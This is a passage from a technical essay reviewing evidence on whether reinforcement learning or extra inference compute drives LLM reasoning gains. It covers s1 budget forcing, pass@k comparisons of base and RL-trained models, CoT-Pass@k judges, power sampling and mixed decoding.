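|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model, bare question | 38.2 | |
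| Oat-Zero-7B | RL | 51.4 | |
| OpenReasoner-Zero-7B | RL | 43.0 | 45.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Imitation of R1 | 28.5 | 54.7 |

The imitation model scores below its base model under the smaller limit and above every other entry under the larger one. It had presumably learned to write chains that often don't fit into 3,000 tokens, and a chain that stops before the answer counts as a failure. The low score may therefore understate what the model had worked out by the cutoff. A fairer test would make it stop and give its best answer so far.

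### Forcing s1 to stop or continue

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) built that test. They collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini Flash Thinking, a reasoning model from Google, write a chain of thought and a solution for each. They selected 1,000 that were well formatted, difficult and varied. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs.

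s1 varies the inference budget with a method called budget forcing. Inserting the marker that ends the chain of thought shortens it, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. Suppressing that marker when the model tries to stop, usually while adding a word such as "Wait", makes the model continue reasoning. The weights stay fixed, so the resulting curve tests the inference claim, this time with a published method of varying the thinking time.

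On the 2024 AIME, s1's accuracy rose with the number of thinking tokens, from 50.0% when the model stopped by itself to 56.7% at about 7,320 tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues made it continue two, four and six times, and accuracy had levelled off by six. Making it continue too many times could send it into repetitive loops, much like the attractors that Rance and colleagues found in models that repeatedly revise their answers.

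Forced continuation raised s1's scores on all three tests, but only by a few problems. AIME has 30 problems, so the rise from 50.0% to 56.7% is a rise from 15 correct answers to 17. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the score rose from 92.6% to 93.0%, which is also two problems. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 science questions, it rose by six questions. Fine-tuning did much more, raising the AIME score from 8 correct answers to 15 before any forcing. The rising part of the curve mostly shows that cutting s1 off early lowers its score, which is weaker support for the inference claim than a large gain from extra thinking would be.

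Muennighoff and colleagues also compared their long chains with parallel sampling. A majority vote over as many as 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not match s1. They took this as support for their view that sequential inference scales better than parallel. But only s1 had the extra training, so a fair test would compare its long chains with a majority vote over its own answers.

DeepSeek's results for other models of the same size suggest that such a vote would have helped. The table gives AIME 2024 scores.

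| Model (32 billion parameters) | Training | One answer | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | RL from the base model | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Imitation of R1, 800,000 samples | 72.6 | 83.3 |
| s1 | Imitation of Gemini, 1,000 samples | 50.0 (56.7 with forcing) | |

Voting added 13.0 points for the RL-trained model and 10.7 for the one that imitated R1, compared with 6.7 for forcing s1 to continue. This shows that models with long chains of thought still benefit from parallel attempts, but not that voting is the better use of compute, because drawing 64 answers takes far more compute than extending one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes the later s1.1 models as combining budget forcing with majority voting and a search method called REBASE.

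### What s1 may have inherited

s1 seems to show that a model can learn to use a long chain of thought without RL. But Gemini Flash Thinking wrote the examples, and Google presumably used RL to train it. If so, s1 may have acquired by imitation a skill that RL had produced in another model. The case is clearer for s1.1, whose worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1.

Alternatively, the skill may already have been in the pre-trained model, and the examples merely brought it out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which incorporates the s1 work, concludes from the success of so few examples that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". Only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked solutions were correct, which supports this interpretation because the model can hardly have learned its mathematics from them. It more likely learned a way of working, such as continuing for thousands of tokens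 and checking intermediate results.

RL is still relevant, because the training claim is about the way of working. The examples also had to be well chosen. Sets of 1,000 chosen at random, for length alone or for variety alone led to AIME scores around 30% worse on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial improvement. An experiment that removed RL entirely would need long worked solutions from people, or from a model with no RL for reasoning.

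R1-Zero has a milder version of the same problem. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to pre-train its base model included many answers written by OpenAI's models, along with a significant volume of reasoning traces. The traces can't have been o1's chains of thought, because the base model's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1. As a further check, DeepSeek applied RL to Qwen2-Math-7B, which also predates o1. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for its developers' instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore work without examples from a reasoning model, although this model scored far below R1-Zero.

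*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur et al., 2025) argues against relying on imitation. One reason to expect this is that imitation rewards a model for resembling its examples, whether or not its answer is right. With a verifier, the model gets feedback on its own attempts and can learn which approaches lead to correct answers. The difference should matter more as chains lengthen, because a long chain has more chances to reach a situation that no example covers.

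DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter models appear to contradict this. The one that imitated R1 scored 72.6%, while the one trained with over 10,000 steps of RL scored only 47.0%. The imitating model also scored higher on the other three benchmarks DeepSeek reported, which covered mathematics, science and programming. But R1 was a much larger model that had already been through RL, and DeepSeek kept only its correct answers for the reasoning part of the training set, so verification had shaped both R1 and the examples. The result shows that copying a strong reasoning model is an efficient way to improve a small one, but it doesn't show how to train the first strong model or how to surpass it. Guo and colleagues draw a similar distinction, and expect that adding RL after imitation would improve their small models substantially.

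The two experiments suggest rewording the training claim. A model seems to need some training on long chains of thought before it can use them well, and RL is one way to provide that training. Once such a model exists, other developers can pass on much of the benefit to their own models by training them on a small set of examples.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Longer answers are often less accurate, but this alone doesn't mean that the extra thinking made them worse. R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest, so its longest chains came on the questions it was most likely to get wrong anyway. Researchers have to vary the length of reasoning on the same questions to tell whether extra thinking reduces accuracy.

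*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema et al., 2025) tested whether longer reasoning can make models less accurate. Gema and colleagues counted a decline only if accuracy fell by more than 2% with confidence intervals that didn't overlap, or if a comparable measure of numerical error grew. Models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic benchmarks as they reasoned for longer, and declined little on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find problems on which larger models do worse. Gema and colleagues then designed five main tasks to find the conditions under which more reasoning hurts accuracy, and they found declines. The inference claim therefore has exceptions, but because they built the tasks to expose failures, the results provide little evidence of how common such failures are in ordinary use.

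Training can also affect whether longer thinking helps. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) varied the length of reasoning in models that answer questions about sound recordings. Without additional training, accuracy fell sharply as the reasoning lengthened. After standard RL, accuracy fluctuated, with no clear benefit from longer reasoning. After RL that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning process, accuracy rose to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%, with chains of only about 35 to 40 tokens.

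This is close to the four-cell comparison that the R1-Zero and s1 papers don't provide. More inference compute hurt the untrained model and helped the trained one, which is the positive interaction the training claim predicts. However, the chains were far shorter than R1-Zero's, and standard RL was not enough to produce the benefit.

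## Giving the base model more attempts

The R1-Zero and s1 papers don't show how their base models would have done with a large inference budget. One way to find out is to let a base model try each problem hundreds of times and count the problems it solves at least once. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this test on a range of models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. With enough attempts, the base models generally solved more problems than their RL-trained versions.

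### Where the curves cross

Most of the tests were in mathematics. The base models were Llama-3.1-8B, three sizes of Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and other teams had already published RL-trained versions of each. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems to the AIME. Each base model and its RL-trained version got the same prompt, temperature and limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. Yue and colleagues sampled 128 answers per problem on most benchmarks and 1,024 on the AIME and another competition set.

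With one attempt per problem, the RL-trained models did better. The base models caught up between tens and hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The pattern was much the same in programming and visual reasoning, although RL there started from models that already had some fine-tuning.

The lists of solved problems also overlap heavily. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had missed.

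Yue and colleagues conclude that current RL makes a model more efficient at finding correct solutions but "does not elicit fundamentally new reasoning patterns", so the base model limits the trained model's reasoning ability. They also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text's words higher probability. The RL-trained model's answers were among those with the lowest perplexity under the base model, though this check used only two problems.

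Training on another model's answers had a different effect. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 had a higher pass@k than its base model at every k tested, so the test can detect an expansion in what a model can solve.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with RL themselves, using 2,000 olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others. The results fill all four cells, with the number of attempts as the inference budget.

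| Qwen2.5-7B | One attempt (%) | 256 attempts (%) | Gain from attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 69.1 | 58.9 |
| After 150 steps of RL | 25.1 | 68.3 | 43.2 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 | 39.5 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 35.6 |

After 450 training steps, the interaction is −23.3 points, meaning that extra attempts raise the trained model's score by 23.3 points less than the base model's. The interaction is also negative in odds, because the extra attempts multiply the base model's odds of success by about 20 and the trained model's by about 4.5. The training claim predicts a positive interaction, but it is about longer chains of thought, while this table varies the number of separate attempts.

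The first 150 steps more than doubled the one-attempt score and barely reduced coverage. The next 300 raised the one-attempt score by only 3.2 points and lowered the 256-attempt score by 4.4. Yue and colleagues' own comparison of six RL algorithms doesn't fully support their claim that base models "consistently" overtake RL-trained ones. Three of the six matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts on the 821 problems, and all six beat it on MATH500, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. The margins are tiny, and more attempts might reverse them, but a modest amount of RL doesn't always reduce coverage noticeably.

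### How a better model can solve fewer problems

Two invented problems show how RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. The first two columns give the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

| | Problem A (%) | Problem B (%) | Average pass@1 (%) | Average pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10 | 2 | 6 | 93 |
| RL-trained model | 80 | 0.1 | 40 | 55 |

The RL-trained model is far better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it at 14 attempts. With a hundred attempts, the base model almost always solves A and has an 87% chance of solving B, while the RL-trained model has about a 10% chance of solving B.

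The model can get worse at B during training because its answers to B rarely give it anything to learn from. If the model writes 16 answers to a question and each has a 2% chance of being right, all 16 are wrong 72% of the time, and GRPO then makes no update from that question. A does produce an update most times it comes up, and those updates make the approach that works on A more likely on every question, including B, where it may not work.

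The example also shows that a crossing can't prove the RL-trained model has lost the ability to solve a problem. With 10,000 attempts, the model would almost certainly solve B as well, because its solution to B has become rarer but hasn't vanished. Similarly, a base model that fails a problem 1,024 times may still be able to solve it with more attempts. In these experiments, "solvable" always means solvable within some number of attempts.

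Less varied output seems to explain only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the RL-trained model's temperature until its output was about as random as the base model's, its coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

They suggest a deeper reason, which is that a language model, unlike AlphaGo Zero, depends on pre-training to produce anything sensible. Attempts that stray far from what pre-training made likely are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so RL tends to reinforce what the model could already do.

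### Lucky guesses and flawed reasoning

Pass@k counts a correct final answer however the model got it. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a thousand attempts could be right by luck on some problems. If base models guess more, their lead at large k is weak evidence about their reasoning.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this and read the solutions to the hardest problems, those solved in under 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, they found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the base model's 25 such problems and 23 of the RL-trained model's 25. On the much smaller AIME sample, they found one for five out of six problems for the base model (leaving out one ambiguous case) and four out of six for the RL-trained model. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that most correct answers in a random sample came from valid reasoning, particularly at larger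 k.

The curves also crossed on the programming problems. This result is harder to dismiss, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) were not convinced. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if the answer is correct and a second language model rates the chain of thought as correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored higher after RL than before it at every k they tested, up to 1,024.

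They also explain how rewarding correct answers can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are sound, sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time, and unsound ones do so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26. Under GRPO, with many answers per question, sound chains have an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36, so training favours sound reasoning even though only the answers are checked. An unsound chain with a right answer still gets +1.69, the same as a sound chain with a right answer, so the effect holds only on average. It weakens when answers are easy to guess. The argument also assumes that the model sometimes succeeds, so it can't show that RL reaches problems the base model would never solve.

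CoT-Pass@k depends on a judge that can detect bad reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested this by damaging 720 correct solutions in controlled ways. One edit changed a single number in the middle of the chain without changing the final answer. The judge model that Wen and colleagues used accepted 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the damaged ones. Two newer judges also failed to detect the damage. They rejected many solutions with a wrong final answer, but the original judge accepted most of those.

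This badly weakens the evidence from CoT-Pass@k, but it is not conclusive. A judge that misses one altered digit in a long, otherwise correct solution might still detect a chain that makes no sense. Taşaltı and colleagues also edited solutions from 2026 reasoning models, whereas Wen and colleagues judged the output of an older base model. CoT-Pass@k differs from ordinary pass@k by an average of 19.7 points on that older generation of models, but by only 4.1 points on current ones, where it adds little.

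People can miss errors too. Yue and colleagues print two of the base model's AIME solutions as examples of correct reasoning. In one of them, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It then treats 437 plus 468 as 805 instead of 905. The two mistakes cancel, so the final answer of 73 is right. The method is sound, but whether this counts as a correct chain of thought depends on how strict the reader is about arithmetic.

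Lucky guessing probably explains some of the base models' lead in mathematics, but it's hard to see how it could explain the programming results. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team whose RL-trained model kept its lead at up to 1,024 attempts, with a persistent gap on a programming benchmark. So base models don't always overtake RL-trained ones when given more attempts, even where guessing is difficult.

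### Equal attempts and equal tokens

The comparisons so far match the number of attempts but not inference compute, because RL usually makes answers longer. The AIME experiment by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, in which answer length doubled, allows a rough correction. They drew 512 answers per problem from Qwen3-4B before and after RL.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
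|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (% solved) | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| RL-trained model (% solved) | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |

When both models get the same number of attempts, the base model catches up with the RL-trained model at 256. But the RL-trained model's answers are twice as long on average, so 64 of its attempts use about as many tokens as 128 of the base model's, roughly 416,000. At that budget, the base model scores 52.5% and the RL-trained model 51.9%. At twice that budget, the base model leads by 61.6% to 57.1%. With tokens matched, the base model therefore catches up at about 128 attempts instead of 256.

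This correction uses average lengths from a separate, smaller run. It also keeps the limit of 8,192 tokens per answer, which probably hurts the RL-trained model more because its answers average about four-fifths of the limit. Taşaltı and colleagues found that raising the token limit alone changed pass@64 by more than 50 points in one of their tests. A proper test would vary both the number of attempts and the length of each one, then compare the models at the same total number of tokens.

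### When nobody can check the answers

A user who gets 256 answers, one of them correct, still has to work out which one it is. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of what a model can do rather than to assess its practical usefulness.

The results from Zhang and colleagues show how much a checker matters. With 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen3-4B base model produced at least one correct answer for 30.0% of the 120 AIME problems. A majority vote over the same answers solved only 16.7%, less than the 19.3% the RL-trained model averaged with a single answer, using about an eighth of the tokens. A majority vote over 16 answers from the RL-trained model solved 25.8%.

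For a user with no verifier, the RL-trained model is the better choice. The base model has an advantage only when the user can check answers easily and reliably, as with formal proofs, and can run hundreds of attempts.

Problem A in the invented example shows why RL can raise the highest score that voting can reach while lowering pass@k. The base model gives the correct answer only 10% of the time, so if one wrong answer comes up 15% of the time, a large vote will settle on that wrong answer. After RL raises the rate of correct answers to 80%, the vote settles on the correct answer.

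### Longer and broader training

The RL training behind these results was small in scale compared with that of frontier models. In the 450-step run, the model learned from about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total, and saw each of its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. A longer run on more varied problems might find solutions that the base model almost never produces.

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and others, claims in its title that prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries". According to Wen and colleagues, Liu's team suspected that earlier experiments had covered only a single domain, such as mathematics, and had stopped before real exploration could begin. The team found new reasoning patterns after long training but also acknowledged a loss of capacity as measured by pass@k. Both can happen because a model may learn a method its base model lacked and still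 lose several others.

In the table from Yue and colleagues, by contrast, training for longer did not help by itself, and coverage fell further with every extra 150 steps. But that run repeated 2,000 mathematics problems, which is the flaw Liu's team saw in earlier work, so we can't infer from it what training on a broader set of problems would do. In another experiment by Yue and colleagues, drawing 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved coverage slightly, but the base model still ended up with higher coverage. They leave open whether much larger RL runs would eventually surpass the base model.

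The kind of problem may also matter. Wen and colleagues cite work by Shojaee and others that found the familiar crossing in mathematics but a different pattern on very complex puzzles. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes controlling the order of the training problems as another way to surpass the base model. In principle this could help with problems like B, because practice on easier versions might raise the model's chance of success enough for the hard version to start producing a training signal.

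### Training for many attempts

Ordinary RL rewards each answer separately, so it doesn't encourage a model to keep a rare approach that might succeed once in a hundred attempts. A developer who plans to sample many answers can train the model for that instead. Chow and others had already done this for best-of-n, and *Compute Aligned Training* (Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) extends the idea to several ways of using many samples.

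The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, shows how much a small improvement in the one-attempt chance p is worth:

weight = N(1 − p)^(N − 1)

Ousherovitch and Tewari multiply each RL update by this weight. With N = 64, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of about 34, and one it solves 10% of the time gets about 0.08. At 50% the weight is practically zero, because 64 attempts will almost certainly include a success anyway. Training therefore concentrates on problems like B.

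Their clearest results come from supervised fine-tuning, where the same idea leads to a slightly different weight. They trained Mistral-7B on MATH problems both in the ordinary way and with the new weighting for N = 64.

| Training | One attempt (%) | 8 attempts (%) | 64 attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.8 | 37.9 | 59.8 |
| Weighted for 64 attempts | 13.5 | 38.7 | 67.6 |

The weighted model scores 2.3 points lower with one attempt and 7.8 points higher with 64. Both models learned from final answers without worked solutions. A model trained this way could raise its pass@64 by spreading its guesses over more plausible answers, which is what critics of pass@k worry about. A separate experiment included worked solutions and trained for majority voting. Its best model scored 26.2% with a vote over 64 answers, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training. That gain is harder to attribute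 to scattered guesses, but it is about the size of the statistical uncertainty.

Ousherovitch and Tewari also applied the weights to GRPO. Ordinary GRPO reached 35.8% with 32 attempts. They report that the weighted versions kept more of the variety that repeated sampling depends on.

These results suggest that lower coverage comes at least partly from what developers choose to reward, and isn't an unavoidable effect of RL. They don't refute the claim that the base model sets the limit, because the comparison is with ordinary training. Refuting it would require a model trained this way to beat its own base model at very large k, on problems where guessing doesn't work.

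### Whether RL raises the ceiling

A reader commenting on Ord's essay about RL scaling objected that Ord's exchange rate between RL and inference compute leaves out the main reason for doing RL, which is to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping. As an example, he asked whether xAI could match Grok 4's performance by giving the pre-RL version 100 times the inference compute. He clearly expected the answer to be no, though he admitted that it wasn't clear how much RL had raised that level.

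In reply, Ord largely accepted the point and repeated his view that RL helps mostly by making longer chains of thought productive, which users then pay for on every question. He didn't predict how the Grok experiment would turn out.

The commenter's evidence was that GPT-5 is much better than GPT-4 when both use a great deal of inference compute. That is surely true, but the two models differ in far more than RL. Ord's evidence was the OpenAI charts discussed earlier, in which every model had already been through some RL. Neither the commenter nor Ord had a curve for a base model.

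Yue and colleagues do have such curves, and their results suggest that the answer depends on how the model uses the extra compute. If it goes into separate attempts and a perfect checker picks the winner, the base model's ceiling is usually at least as high as the RL-trained model's. With a majority vote, the base model's ceiling is much lower, as the Qwen3-4B results show and OpenAI's voting scores for GPT-4o and o1 suggest. Pass@k provides no direct evidence about a single long chain of thought, which is what Ord and the commenter were mostly discussing.

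Epoch AI goes further than the commenter. It says RL made some tasks possible that a model couldn't do before "with any amount of test-time compute", including many of the tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Epoch AI offers no data for this. Taken literally, the claim contradicts Yue and colleagues, but in practice both could be right because the tasks differ so much in length.

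Suppose a task takes 50 steps and every step has to be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about once in 70,000 attempts, and needs around 49,000 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. With 100 steps, it would need over 3 billion attempts for the same chance. If RL raises the reliability of each step to 99%, the model completes the 50-step task on its first attempt 61% of the time. The base model could still solve the task in principle, but it would take too long to be practical, and someone would also have to recognise the successful attempt.

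The base-model AIME solutions that Yue and colleagues print are only about a thousand tokens long. For solutions that short, a thousand attempts can make up for unreliable steps. On tasks that take a person hours, the number of attempts needed could easily be impractically large, and RL would then have a much larger practical effect than the crossing curves suggest. Running a base model a few hundred times on METR's shorter tasks and plotting its success rate against task length would be a reasonable test.

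## Changing how the base model is sampled

Giving a base model hundreds of attempts mainly helps a user who can recognise the correct one. It would be more useful to spend the extra compute on a single answer that is more likely to be right, without a checker or any retraining. If some way of sampling from the base model did this as well as RL does, developers could skip the RL, and users who wanted better answers could pay for extra compute on each question. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 test how well such sampling works.

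### Sharpening the distribution

Yue and colleagues argued that RL mostly makes a model favour solutions its base model could already produce. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, reasoned that one could then favour those solutions directly. Their method, power sampling, aims to draw whole answers with a probability proportional to

p(answer)^α

where p is the probability the base model gives to the complete text and α is a number above 1. They mostly use α = 4. An answer that was four times as likely as another then becomes 4⁴ = 256 times as likely.

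Sampling at a low temperature differs from this because it sharpens each token's probability distribution separately, without accounting for what comes after. Suppose a model starts a solution with "Factor" 40% of the time and then always writes the same solution. The other 60% of the time it starts with "Expand" and writes one of six different solutions, each with an overall probability of 10%.

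| First word | Base model (%) | Temperature 1/4 (%) | Power sampling, α = 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 40 | 16 | 98 |
| Expand | 60 | 84 | 2 |

Low-temperature sampling raises the probability of each first word to the fourth power, giving 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so the more common word remains more likely. Power sampling raises the probability of each full solution to the fourth power before adding them up. This gives 0.4⁴ and 6 × 0.1⁴, so the word that leads to the single most probable solution becomes more likely. Karan and Du expect this to help with reasoning, because a step can look promising and still leave the model with only improbable ways to continue.

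Nobody can draw from this distribution directly, since that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du approximate it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which only has to compare two texts at a time:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
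3. The program keeps the new version with probability min(1, [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old)/q(new)). Here q is the chance that a rewrite would produce that version, so the last factor corrects for rewrites that come up often.
4. After ten rewrites, the model adds another block and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

At no point does anything check whether the answer is correct.

### Reported gains and their cost

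Karan and Du compared base models using power sampling with versions of the same models trained by GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Model and test | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
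| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from GRPO. Sampling at low temperature, which needs no extra compute, achieved 67% on its own. Power sampling beat GRPO on the HumanEval programming problems, but GRPO training had used only mathematics problems. Its large lead over GRPO with Phi-3.5-mini comes mostly from a gain of 51.9 points over the base model, of which low temperature alone gave 37.2. The rest comes from a GRPO run that barely improved the model's mathematics and made its programming worse.

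Power sampling generates about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, where N is the number of rewrites per block, T is the length of the answer and B is the length of a block. Karan and Du's settings give a factor of 8.84, but the approximation is too low for short answers, and adding up the blocks one by one gives about 14. The factor grows with the length of the answer, so a 6,500-token chain of thought would require generating around 85 times as many tokens as usual with the same block length. Karan and Du point out that, for the same number of questions, power sampling with their settings generates about as many tokens as one pass of GRPO. But a developer runs that pass only once, while power sampling generates the extra tokens every time the model answers a question.

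The final answers were short in every case, averaging 600 tokens on MATH500 for the base model, 679 with power sampling and 671 after GRPO. GRPO's gain in this experiment is therefore almost entirely what Ord calls the RL boost, the improvement at a fixed output length. Power sampling obtained much of that boost through extra inference, but the experiment doesn't test whether power sampling could replace RL that teaches a model to reason for thousands of tokens.

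### Best-of-n gets most of the way

Researchers soon made the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many partial answers in parallel and reports accuracy comparable to the original sampler's at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) and *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) concentrate the rewriting on positions where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain.

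Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, doubt that these samplers come close to the power distribution. They argue that competing versions of a long text differ so much in probability that a sampler nearly always keeps the more likely one, whatever the value of α. If so, picking the most likely answer should work about as well. They tested this by drawing 16 answers at low temperature and submitting the one with the highest average log-probability per token. In a second version, they paused generation every 64 tokens, kept the four most probable partial answers and copied them to restore the group of 16. These are their MATH500 scores.

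| Model | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Best of 16 | Best of 16 with copying | Power-SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.0 | 63.1 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 38.9 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 46.6 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, plain best-of-16 recovers 89% of Power-SMC's gain over ordinary sampling, though most of that comes from the low temperature. Power-SMC scores 7.5 points higher than low-temperature sampling alone, and plain best-of-16 recovers 4.1 of those points, while the version with copying recovers 6.9. On GPQA, the copying version did worse than Power-SMC and plain best-of-16 did slightly better for all three models. Talwar and colleagues didn't include Karan and Du's slower sampler in this comparison.

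They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution much more closely, by rewarding answers to which the original model assigns high probability. Qwen2.5-7B then collapsed into answers that were far too short. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so very short texts are often the most probable. The usual samplers avoid this problem only because they don't fully match the power distribution. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already wrote answers of a sensible length, and its fine-tuned version scored 78.4% on MATH500, the best result for that model. Power sampling does seem to improve short answers, but the theory behind it doesn't explain why very well.

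Power sampling can also interfere with other uses of inference compute. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, used it to generate the answers for a majority vote. Accuracy fell in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 18.5 points. Suppose three solutions lead to the right answer, each with a probability of 15%, and one wrong solution has a probability of 25%. In an ordinary vote, the right answer leads by 45% to 25%. With α = 4, the wrong solution gets 2.6 times the combined weight of the three correct ones, so the wrong answer wins.

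### Power sampling on the AIME

The Qwen3-4B experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which RL raised the score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%, is a harder test. They ran Karan and Du's sampler with the same α and number of rewrites, and limited every method's final output to 8,192 tokens.

On MATH-500, power sampling improved three base models by 2.4 to 3.5 points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from RL. These shares are far below the 87% above, partly because Zhang and colleagues sampled their baseline at a temperature of 0.6, which already included some sharpening.

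Power sampling gave no consistent gain on the AIME. It and ordinary sampling both scored 10.0% on the problems from 2022 to 2024. On the 2025 problems, power sampling scored 13.8% and ordinary sampling 9.6%, but taking the most probable token at every step scored 13.3%. With the larger Qwen3-8B, power sampling did worse than ordinary sampling on both the 2024 and 2025 problems.

It also damaged the longer answers. The share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors probable text may produce more of it. On problems this hard, the base model's most probable solution is also usually wrong, and sharpening produces that wrong solution more often.

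### Borrowing 4% of the tokens

Zhang and colleagues then asked how little help the base model would need from the RL-trained one. In their mixed decoder, both models process the same text at every step. The base model samples the next token as usual unless the two models differ on which token is most probable, in which case the decoder uses the RL model's most probable token. This happened at about 4% of positions.

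| Method | AIME score (%) | Share of the RL gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48 | negative |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% |
| Same start, plus the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.74 | 51% |
| RL model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 18.44 | 90.5% |
| RL model | 19.32 | 100% |

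The 95% interval for the mixed decoder's share is 77% to 109%. On MATH-500, the decoder recovered between 86% and 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family, so the result isn't limited to Qwen3-4B.

On one AIME problem, a token borrowed from the RL model prompted a check that the base model could do but had not started itself. The problem asks for the number of pairs of integers that satisfy an equation with two families of solutions, and the base model failed it all 16 times. The mixed decoder found 51 pairs in one family and 67 in the other and added them to get 118. The base model's first choice was then to start a new section, while the RL model's was "Wait". After "Wait", the base model wrote most of a check for overlap, found one pair that belonged to both families, and gave the correct answer of 117.

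In 38 successful solutions to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording. Opening and pause words such as "Wait", together with the prefix "Re-", made up 2.6%.

Making the base model write "Wait" more often doesn't work when fixed rules decide where the word goes. The RL model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per answer and the base model 0.3 times, so Zhang and colleagues tried inserting it by rule. One rule inserted it when the model started a new section straight after a formula, which more than halved the base model's score. Another inserted it whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens, and all 282 answers that received six or more insertions were wrong.

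The positions where RL has most changed the probabilities are easy to find. The base model tends to be uncertain there, and a simple classifier can identify them very accurately from only the base model's confidence and the token's position. Choosing the right token is harder. At positions where the base and RL models disagree, using the base model's most likely token added only 1.5 points to the "Alright" opening, compared with 5.2 for the RL model's token.

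### Nearly twice as long

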